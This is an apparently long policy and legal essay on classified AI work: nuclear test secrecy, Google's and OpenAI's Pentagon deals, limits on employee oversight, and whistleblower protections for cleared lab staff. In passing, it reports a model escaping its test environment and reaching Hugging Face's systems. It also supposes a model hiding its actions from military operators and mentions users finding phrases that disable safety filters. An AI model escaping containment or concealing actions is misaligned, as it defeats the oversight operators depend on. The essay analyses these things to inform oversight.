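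The five-year rule could also conflict with Part 117. When a classified contract ends, the contractor must return the government's material, though it can normally keep copies for two years. A lab required to keep redacted results into a third year would need the customer's permission, and federal law would probably prevail if the customer refused. There would be no conflict if the lab never received the detailed results, as Anthropic's 2025 card suggests, but then the lab would have nothing to redact, and the public version can look complete without them.

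SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban may matter more than the redaction rule. If a lab knows that a classified test found its model poses a nuclear danger, it can keep quiet about the test, but it can't lawfully claim that the model poses no such danger. Proving a violation would be difficult because the evidence would be classified.

Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility that the Atomic Energy Act prevents states from regulating nuclear information at all. They were discussing SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it mainly requires disclosure and makes an exception for federal law.

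### Secrecy and the problem of checking

There is a strong argument for withholding the details of nuclear results. A list of questions that a model answered correctly would show weapon builders which model to use and what to ask. The NNSA's indicators would help them phrase requests that the classifier would miss. Even a list of wrong answers could help them by ruling out false leads.

Secrecy was effective in 1940, when physicists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong, and ignored graphite for the rest of the war, according to Quist, whom Mark and Scher quote. The Germans relied instead on heavy water and could never get enough of it.

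But secrecy also means outsiders have to trust the lab and the agency. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits if people believe the model is safe, and the NNSA helped design the safeguard whose accuracy it checked. Both may have done careful work, but an independent scientist can't find out how hard the experts tried to break Claude, whether they tested it without its safeguards, or whether newer models do worse. The problem is growing beyond nuclear weapons. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models it covers, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

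Secret test results sometimes reach the news anyway, and the versions that get out can be misleading. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official later confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, which left the public with two very different accounts of what a commercial AI model could do.

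Cleared outside reviewers could examine the full results, but only a few federal agencies can grant access to Restricted Data, so the government would choose the reviewers and would have to approve any detailed disagreement they published. It would be more practical for the NNSA to publish a short statement about each model it tests. The statement could give the model's version, the number of expert hours, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the agency still had serious concerns after any fixes, all without revealing a test question. A statement of serious concern could attract weapon builders to the model, so the agency might have to delay it until the lab had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. Neither remedy would work if the model's weights were already public, which is a reason to test open-weight models before release.

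## What colleagues may know: classified work inside Google and OpenAI

In late April 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks. Google's AI researchers learned of it from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Google's management hadn't told them, although the agreement's existence wasn't classified and the Pentagon announced it in a press release within days. Much of how the military uses the models is classified, however, and few of the people who built Gemini could lawfully learn the details.

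### Need-to-know inside a company

Need-to-know restricts access even among employees with the same clearance, regardless of seniority. A vice president with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read a Secret file from another team's project. A manager with no clearance can set an engineer's pay and approve their vacation without knowing what classified work the engineer does.

Staff do classified work in approved rooms or at government sites, on computers the government has authorized, and can't take their notes back to their desks. They also can't discuss the work in ordinary email, chat or video calls. Even one classified sentence in a chat message would be a data spill. The Defense Department's classified cloud systems are separate from its ordinary ones and are graded Impact Level 6 for classified data and Impact Level 7 for the most sensitive, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands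 its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

AI labs, by contrast, usually let staff see one another's work. Google has long kept most of its code in a single repository that most of its engineers can read. Researchers change teams, look at each other's results and argue in open forums. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a first-hand account by a research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon agreement, describes a discussion channel for all of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. When he posted there in February opposing a military deal, more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart.

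This openness is useful technically as well as socially, because people outside a project often notice its mistakes. If a model misbehaves only on classified prompts, a cleared engineer can't show the failure to the team that trained it. The engineer has to invent an unclassified example that triggers the same fault, and may not succeed.

### The Maven protest of 2018

In the fall of 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most staff outside the cloud division didn't know about it until February 2018, when questions spread on internal message boards, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). More than 4,000 employees, about 5 percent of the full-time staff, signed a petition against the project, and at least 12 resigned.

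Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, had assured staff that the technology wouldn't fly drones or launch weapons. The petition's signers replied that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reprints part of the petition.

A smaller protest concerned classified work more directly. Nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. The air gap would have helped Google earn certifications for handling sensitive government data that Amazon and Microsoft already had. According to one of Bloomberg News' four unnamed sources, Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, heard the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another source said only that the group had reduced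 the feature's scope. The feature wasn't technically hard, so Google could have given the work to other engineers. The refusal mattered mainly because colleagues heard about it and joined in.

Google let the Maven contract expire in March 2019 without canceling it. Trope thinks the company probably had no right to cancel, since ordinary defense contracts oblige a company to keep working during a dispute. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

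Google's management wasn't especially open in 2018 either. Greene told staff the contract was worth $9 million, when Google reportedly expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million later. She then admitted the figure was wrong and said she hadn't corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked. But employees could learn what Maven was for, and they had places to discuss it.

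### The road to the 2026 agreement

The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* describes how Google returned to defense work in stages. In 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI principles. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Gemini as its first model. By March 2026 Google and the Pentagon were discussing classified networks.

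Turner spent those months trying to stop a deal. He and some friends gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Google discouraged organizing in its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted to his posts and wrote to them privately. Senior managers told him not to worry because the company wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" agreement. On April 27, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Google signed the deal the same day, and Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal.

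The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it couldn't verify them. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. It says the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. Under the reported terms, Google can't veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

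Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military, but the memo didn't explicitly mention the agreement, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues still hadn't heard of the agreement a week later.

Several people left Google. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying "Google management has lost its moral compass", a quote that Collins (2026) used as a headline. Dean left in August without publicly linking his departure to the deal. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, quit over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She is Italian and lives in London, so she could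 not ordinarily have obtained a US clearance to see how the Pentagon used Google's models.

### What changed at Google

Classification explains only part of the difference between 2018 and 2026. Staff knew the disputed terms within about a day of the signing and still couldn't change them.

One reason is that Google had made it harder for them to organize. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google had also fired more than two dozen people in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Layoffs across the industry made threats to resign less effective. Google's competitors OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. Google's managers could therefore argue that saying no was dangerous and wouldn't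 keep AI off classified networks.

The type of contract matters more for the future. Maven had a stated use that employees could judge. The 2026 agreement provides a general-purpose model for any lawful use, so staff have no particular project to oppose. Google still turns down some military work when it knows the purpose. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Turner credits Google for that review but asks how the company can weigh benefits against harms when it doesn't know the harms.

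How little Google can see depends on the technical setup, which isn't public. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software would send requests to Gemini without the military getting the model itself. In commercial use, those requests go to Google's servers, where the company can check them. Turner guesses that Google instead places servers inside the military's own isolated network, with no connection back, and the April letter also assumed isolated networks. If that's right, the reassurance was accurate, but Google couldn't supervise how the military uses Gemini, because the air gap that nine engineers refused to build in 2018 would keep its own staff out.

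### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, OpenAI promises to run the models only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and classifiers that it controls. It also promises that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government use the system, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

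On March 2, after criticism from staff and customers, OpenAI announced extra wording that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

| | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
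| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Can't independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them without human oversight |
| Safety settings | OpenAI decides | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Cleared company staff | Engineers and safety researchers | None in the reported terms |
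| Source of the terms | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Press reports from an unnamed source |

OpenAI's terms look stronger than Google's, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's contract as more permissive. But OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and, as Bullock told Nolan, other parts of its contract could weaken them.

### What cleared researchers can check

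OpenAI says its setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. To do that, cleared researchers need to see at least some of the military users' prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI hasn't explained how much these researchers see, whether they can look without asking the customer, or how many of them there are.

A researcher with full access to the text of a request might still be unable to tell whether it breaks the contract. For example, a classifier could flag a request to rank 200 people by their movements and contacts. The request breaks the contract if those people are Americans and the purpose is to monitor them, but probably not if they are foreign fighters. The researcher would need to know where the list came from and what the analysts meant to do with it, and the government could decide that a contractor has no need to know those things.

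The contract wording makes this harder. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the word "intentionally" could leave room for surveillance that is a by-product of another task, and that the prohibitions depend on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets for itself. A researcher reading a transcript can see what the model did, but not what its user intended or how a government lawyer classified the operation. The weapons clause has a similar gap, because a transcript may not show whether an officer reviewed the model's recommendation before anyone acted on it.

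Researchers are better placed to find technical faults. They could notice that the model invents sources in intelligence summaries, or that users have found a phrase that disables a filter. They could also act on what they found, provided OpenAI does control the safety stack. Tillipman thinks the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can block a use before it happens, while contract remedies usually come months later. She also sees a conflict in the agreement, which leaves unclear whether OpenAI's control or the Pentagon's right to "all lawful purposes" prevails if the stack blocks something lawful. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

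### Whom they can tell

OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover what happens after a cleared researcher finds a problem. Under the ordinary rules, the researcher can discuss the details with colleagues who have the right clearance and a need-to-know, and with the government customer. The company's senior management official, who must have a clearance, should be able to hear everything.

That person may not be senior in OpenAI as a whole. If a government subsidiary holds the clearance and the parent is excluded from classified information, the parent's chief executive, directors and uncleared safety staff can't hear the details. Nothing public shows whether Altman, OpenAI's directors or its safety committee members have clearances. A director who had one from an earlier government career would still need to be granted access to this work.

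An uncleared executive can receive an unclassified version, but it's hard to write one that is both safe and useful. Suppose a researcher concludes that a military unit is using the model to choose targets with no real human review. The sentence "they crossed our weapons red line" contains no names or places, but it reveals how the military uses the system, which could be secret. Under the standard nondisclosure agreement, the researcher would have to check with an authorized official before sharing it, and that official could work for the customer whose conduct is in question.

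Even without a clearance, the board could vote to end the agreement or let it lapse on a trusted researcher's advice alone. But directors would have to give up a major customer and risk the treatment that Anthropic received, for reasons they couldn't examine or explain to employees or investors. If the government denied the problem, the directors couldn't judge who was right.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. Tillipman points out that the misuse would already have happened by then, and leaving might not be possible at once. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement. Altman described the limits of the company's role to employees at a staff meeting, saying, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

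### The contract papers

More evidence appeared in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The papers describe OpenAI's classified deployment as an amendment to OpenAI Public Sector LLC's 2025 prototype agreement. The amendment, dated February 27, provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world.

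It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The heading suggests that the two sides agreed on some form of oversight, but it doesn't show who oversees whom. The section might give OpenAI's researchers a right to inspect logs, or it might give the Pentagon control over changes to the model. The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but those companies' agreements may include one, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

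The 2025 agreements with all four companies show that the labs also receive secrets from the government. The Pentagon may brief the companies on missions and threats to "inform development" of their technology, and some briefings take place in classified settings. A researcher who attends one may learn of a good reason to change how a model handles something such as satellite images, but be unable to share it with the uncleared team that trains the model. The team would have to trust the request or turn it down without knowing what was at stake.

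The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on the most disputed document, a version of the OpenAI contract labeled P00003. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page shows that both sides signed a version of P00003 on February 6.

OpenAI said that the disputed document was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract didn't contain it. The government's account changed. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised the correct one, without a date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.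 The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received carries a draft marking. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither side is a neutral party.)

OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, so the phrase may well have been a rejected proposal. Outsiders can't confirm this from the later February 27 version of the contract, because the government redacted all the text under the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models".

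If the government was free to release the page to a newspaper, OpenAI was presumably free to show it to its own safety staff, who might have had strong views on a request for a model that rarely refuses, whether or not the company accepted it. The papers don't show whether anyone asked them. Much of what employees don't know about these deals seems to be withheld for ordinary commercial confidentiality, which a lab can relax if its contracts allow.

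### Does a small cleared group keep a lab open?

There is a reasonable case for confining classified work to a few people, since everyone else can go on publishing, debating, and working with foreign colleagues. The cleared few also provide some scrutiny where there might otherwise be none. A cleared researcher at OpenAI, for example, might be able to find out whether the company's models were used in a particular airstrike. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, and when Bloomberg News asked chief executive Dario Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

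Critics argue that this arrangement hides the uses that most need scrutiny. Google's employees wrote in April that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Labs look for signs of deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Turner fears that nobody with the right training will read it on an isolated military network, where a misbehaving model could also do unusual damage. The obvious remedy is cleared safety researchers like those OpenAI has promised, if they have access to the chain of thought.

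The first view is more convincing about research, and the second about use. A lab can let every employee read its training code while only a handful know what its military customer does with the finished model. Those few are unlikely to be typical of the staff. Noncitizens can't join them, with very narrow exceptions, and people who object to military work probably won't volunteer. An all-staff forum like DeepMind's includes both groups.

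Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a company would set up a seven-member review body, drawn mostly from its AI researchers. Two or three members would hold Top Secret clearances, and the rest would stay uncleared so that the body remained independent of classification rules. The cleared members would examine a classified deployment and tell the others, in unclassified terms, whether it met the company's standards and broadly why. If the others doubted the summary, they could ask a second cleared person, possibly from outside the company, to review the work separately. The body couldn't block a contract, but each year all AI staff would learn how often executives had overruled it.

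The proposal depends on Turner's doubtful legal claim that the government has no authority to classify these summaries because they are the company's own professional judgments. But anyone who restates classified information in new words creates a classified document, whoever their employer is. A one-word summary such as "compliant" would usually be safe to share, but an explanation of why a deployment failed might not be. Anyone with access to sensitive compartmented information may also have to submit a summary for government review before uncleared colleagues can read it. The framework partly accounts for this by offering members outside lawyers and suspending their duty to report if those lawyers find a real legal risk.

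The company and the government could avoid much of the problem by agreeing in the contract on what cleared reviewers may tell the board. Turner's plan would also require the company to refuse contracts where classification prevented oversight, a condition the Pentagon would probably have rejected in 2026. His easier suggestion is to tell AI staff each year how many reviews secrecy had left incomplete. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the plan to two senior policy officials in April. Turner never received their assessment, and Google signed without adopting the plan.

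## How a cleared employee can raise an alarm

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had done three years of research there and at OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He also warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had more than 115 million views a day later. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested.

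Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Within days, three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate were backing the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

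None of this coverage suggests that Coxon's warning drew on classified information. A cleared employee whose warning relied on such information would have to raise it very differently.

### If the evidence were classified

Suppose a cleared researcher finds that a model on a military network is hiding some of its actions from its operators, and the military's use of the model is classified. Describing this on X would break the researcher's nondisclosure agreement and could be a crime under the Espionage Act, which has no public interest exception. Resigning first wouldn't help, because the agreement lasts for life.

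The researcher could still post a general opinion that labs are moving too fast, perhaps after a government review of the draft, but would have to leave out the evidence. A colleague in Hubinger's position couldn't publicly confirm the details. Senators could hear the details only in a secure setting and couldn't repeat them to voters.

Coxon's post on X had little legal protection, even though nothing suggests it contained secrets. The main whistleblower laws that might apply to a lab's staff protect reports to particular officials or managers, not public posts.

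### Where the employee can go

The researcher can raise the alarm within the company by telling a supervisor, the security officer or the senior management official, if that person is authorized to hear the details. This is the fastest way to get a technical fault fixed, but it may fail if the company fears losing the contract or if its top executives aren't cleared.

A cleared researcher can tell the **contracting agency** all the details, and the agency can change how it uses the model. But the official who manages the contract may work in the office whose conduct worries the researcher.

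An **inspector general**, the internal watchdog of a department or agency, is more independent. The Defense Department's inspector general runs a hotline that accepts classified complaints over classified networks. For intelligence work, a 1998 law also created a formal route to Congress for reporting an "urgent concern". Both contractors and government employees can use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

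Under the 1998 procedure, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. If the inspector general doesn't forward the complaint, the employee can contact the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to protect the classified material. The committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, which an ordinary congressional office lacks.

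### Which laws protect the employee's job

The three most important federal statutes all protect reports of lawbreaking, mismanagement, wasted money, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee needs only to reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of these.

| Statute | Who it covers | Protected recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
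| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors, except on intelligence matters | Company officials who handle misconduct, contract managers, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement, courts, Members of Congress | The agency can order reinstatement and back pay, and the employee can later sue |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3234 | Employees of contractors to the CIA, the NSA and certain other intelligence agencies | Supervisors, heads of the company or agency, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees | Whatever procedures the President sets up |
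| 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), on clearances only | Employees of any federal agency's contractors | Agency supervisors and heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees by the urgent concern route | Appeal within the government, with damages of up to $300,000 |

Section 4701 gives the best remedy because it lets an employee go to court. The employee has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency then has 30 days to decide. If the agency refuses relief, or 210 days pass without a decision, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury trial.

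The statute may not cover every lab. It defines a contractor as someone with a contract or grant, and OpenAI's 2025 "other transaction agreement" might not count as either. A court might also have to decide whether a researcher employed by OpenAI's parent company counts as a contractor's employee when the subsidiary holds the award.

The statute also excludes disclosures that relate to an intelligence agency's activities or that the employee discovered while working for one. Section 3234, titled *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* in the U.S. Code, covers many of those cases. It bars managers at both the agency and the company from firing, demoting or threatening a contractor's employee for a protected report. The report can be oral and can be part of the employee's normal duties, which matters for safety researchers whose job is to find problems.

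A company can't excuse retaliation by saying an agency official asked for it, unless the official gave a binding order and had the authority to do so. That exception could matter a good deal if an agency ordered a lab to take a researcher off a project. Section 3234 also leaves enforcement to the President and doesn't give the employee an express right to sue.

### Retaliation through the clearance

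An agency can suspend an employee's clearance, which ends their classified work without the agency having to ask the company to fire them. Section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code forbids officials to suspend a clearance in retaliation for a protected report. The employee has 90 days to appeal within the contracting agency, and can appeal a final refusal to the Director of National Intelligence within another 60 days.

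The employee can win an appeal if the report was only a "contributing factor" in the agency's decision, unless the agency shows that it would probably have done the same anyway. The people deciding the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat.

The subsection has bigger gaps than its standard of proof. An employee can't appeal a suspension of up to a year if the agency imposed it to investigate, and the agency's head can certify that it needs to last longer. The subsection also gives courts no power to review the outcome. It restricts only agency personnel, so it doesn't directly cover a company manager who sends DCSA a damaging report about a critic. If DCSA suspended the critic's clearance in good faith based on that report, the employee would have to pursue the company under one of the other laws.

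The Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Egan*, which is why courts rarely review clearance decisions, can also block a lawsuit against the company. The law firm Jenner & Block describes a case in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that it couldn't hear a former contractor employee's retaliation claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Other courts have refused to examine a suspension from work that resulted directly from the loss of a clearance. A lab employee with a good case under § 4701 could face the same obstacle if the lab said it dismissed the employee for no longer having a clearance.

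### Snowden's position in 2013

Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, an NSA contractor, when he gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance programs. The journalists began publishing in June 2013. That August, President Obama said Snowden had had other ways to raise his concerns, and cited a directive Obama had signed in 2012 to protect intelligence whistleblowers.

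Obama was right that Snowden had an official channel, since contractors could already use the urgent concern procedure, but Snowden couldn't count on keeping his job if he used it. The directive's protections against dismissal applied to government employees, and § 3234 didn't exist yet. The general law for defense contractors mainly covered waste and wrongdoing connected with contracts, so it was a poor fit for a complaint about surveillance policy. The parallel law for civilian agencies' contractors, *41 USC 4712*, was a pilot program.

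Congress has since closed much of this gap. It enacted § 3234 for intelligence agencies' own employees in 2014. In January 2018 it extded both § 3234 and the protection against losing a clearance to contractors' employees. In 2022 it extended the ban on reprisals to threats of reprisal, lowered the threshold for protected reports from "gross mismanagement" to "mismanagement", and began protecting reports that contractors' employees make to their own company. Progress has slowed since. The intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has several sections on AI but none whose title mentions whistleblowers.

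Someone in Snowden's job today would have legal protection for taking the same concerns to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. Giving the documents to journalists would still be illegal. It is also unclear whether an official complaint from Snowden would have achieved anything, because the government had already briefed the committees on its collection of Americans' phone records and a secret court had approved the collection. A lab employee who objects to a military use of AI that government lawyers have approved could face the same problem.

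### Is a dangerous model a protected subject?

Many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking and so didn't cover their concerns.

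The three federal statutes are broader than that. The clause on "substantial and specific danger" applies even if no law was broken, so a dangerous capability can qualify, but it is difficult to show that the danger is specific. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), which concerned the same phrase in the law for federal employees, an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

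By that test, a classified result showing that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent would be a strong case, especially if the lab planned to release the model the next week. A model that hides its actions on a military network would probably qualify if it could affect weapons or patients, but the case would be less clear if it only summarized documents. A researcher's belief that current alignment methods will fail on some future system would be the hardest case, because the harm could be enormous but experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might come. Coxon's warning, as reported, was closer to this kind.

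The urgent concern procedure is narrower still. It covers only problems that relate to an intelligence activity, and it excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An inspector general could accept a complaint that an intelligence agency had ignored a failed safety test, but might treat an argument that the lab should stop training larger models as a policy disagreement.

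Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They doubt that current law would have clearly protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand. Employees of a defense contractor might be better protected than Sayidali and colleagues suggest, because the danger clause in § 4701 isn't limited to dangers that arise from the contract. A lab's defense work could therefore give its staff some protection for warnings about its commercial models, though I know of no reason to assume a court would read the clause that broadly.

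### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a danger, even if no one has broken a law. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety evaluator would qualify but a sales engineer probably wouldn't. These employees can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

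SB 53 sets a high threshold. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, the danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law's definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an employee worried about a lawful military operation might get no help from SB 53, even if the operation could kill hundreds of people.

SB 53 can't authorize the attorney general's staff to hear classified details, but a federal inspector general would count as a federal authority under the law. A cleared safety researcher in San Francisco could therefore take the classified evidence to the inspector general and claim SB 53's protection against being fired for doing so.

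### The federal AI whistleblower bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would apply to AI workers across the country. It would protect reports of federal lawbreaking and of failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who discovered that a lab was guarding its model weights badly could report it without proving a theft.

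The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any Member or committee of Congress, and managers who can deal with the problem, but not a post on X. Employees would complain to the Labor Department first and could sue if it hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't use contracts or arbitration clauses to avoid them. The bill also covers former employees, so it could help someone whose old employer punished them for speaking to Congress after they left.

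The bill doesn't mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who gave classified information to a regulator who lacks clearance would lose its protection. The bill's list of recipients could mislead people, because being on it doesn't entitle an official to receive classified information. The U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, which applies to the Energy Department's contractors, deals with the problem more directly. It covers people in the department's defense work who take appropriate steps, following official guidance, to protect the information they disclose. It might apply to a lab employee working under contract on nuclear-related tests of a model.

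As of June 2026, the latest action on Grassley's bill was its referral to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the Judiciary chairman in support of the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the language's best chance of a vote, but it was still a proposal when they wrote in August.

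### The contractor bill

Another bill, which isn't about AI, would do more for cleared employees. The Senate passed its version on May 21, 2026. The text in congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026) would remove the intelligence exception from § 4701, giving intelligence contractors' employees the same route to court as other defense contractors' employees. It would also protect people who refuse an order that would make them break a law or regulation related to a contract.

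The bill covers former employees only if they made their report before leaving. A researcher who resigned first and then gave a warning, as Coxon did, would not be covered.

The House passed its own version unanimously on July 20, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026). But according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*, the House text leaves out intelligence contractors, and the two chambers still had to reconcile their versions. If the House version prevails, intelligence contractors' employees, who do the most secret work, will still have the weakest remedy.

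### Do the channels work?

Defenders of the official channels argue that these channels get evidence to people who can check it. An inspector general can demand documents and interview witnesses, while readers of a viral post have to decide whether to trust its author. Official complaints can also have large effects. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed an "urgent concern" complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and six weeks later the House opened an impeachment inquiry.

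The process can break down, as it did in the same case when the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint from the committees past the seven-day deadline, even though the inspector general had found it credible. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, whose office would handle many complaints from defense contractors' staff. A lab employee with a complaint about the administration's own use of AI has some reason to doubt that the next inspector general would feel free to pursue it.

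Proving retaliation is also difficult. A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs in 2017 warned that the guidelines for judging clearances are broad enough to support almost any security concern an official might invent. But he had found that most retaliation leaves a paper trail, which employees can sometimes get through a public records request. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, an official guide, tells employees to take complaints about clearance reprisals to their agency's inspector general.

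There is less evidence on how long contractors' cases take. GAO found in 2015 that the Justice Department didn't tell FBI whistleblowers when to expect decisions and didn't always follow its own rules, but FBI employees have a separate system. Even the statutory deadlines are slow for AI, since a lab may have replaced the model in question by the time § 4701 allows a lawsuit, seven months after the complaint.

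The closest example from a company that now owns a frontier lab is SpaceX. Employees there who complained about Elon Musk's missing disclosures reportedly lost their jobs, and the federal reviews have still produced no known findings.

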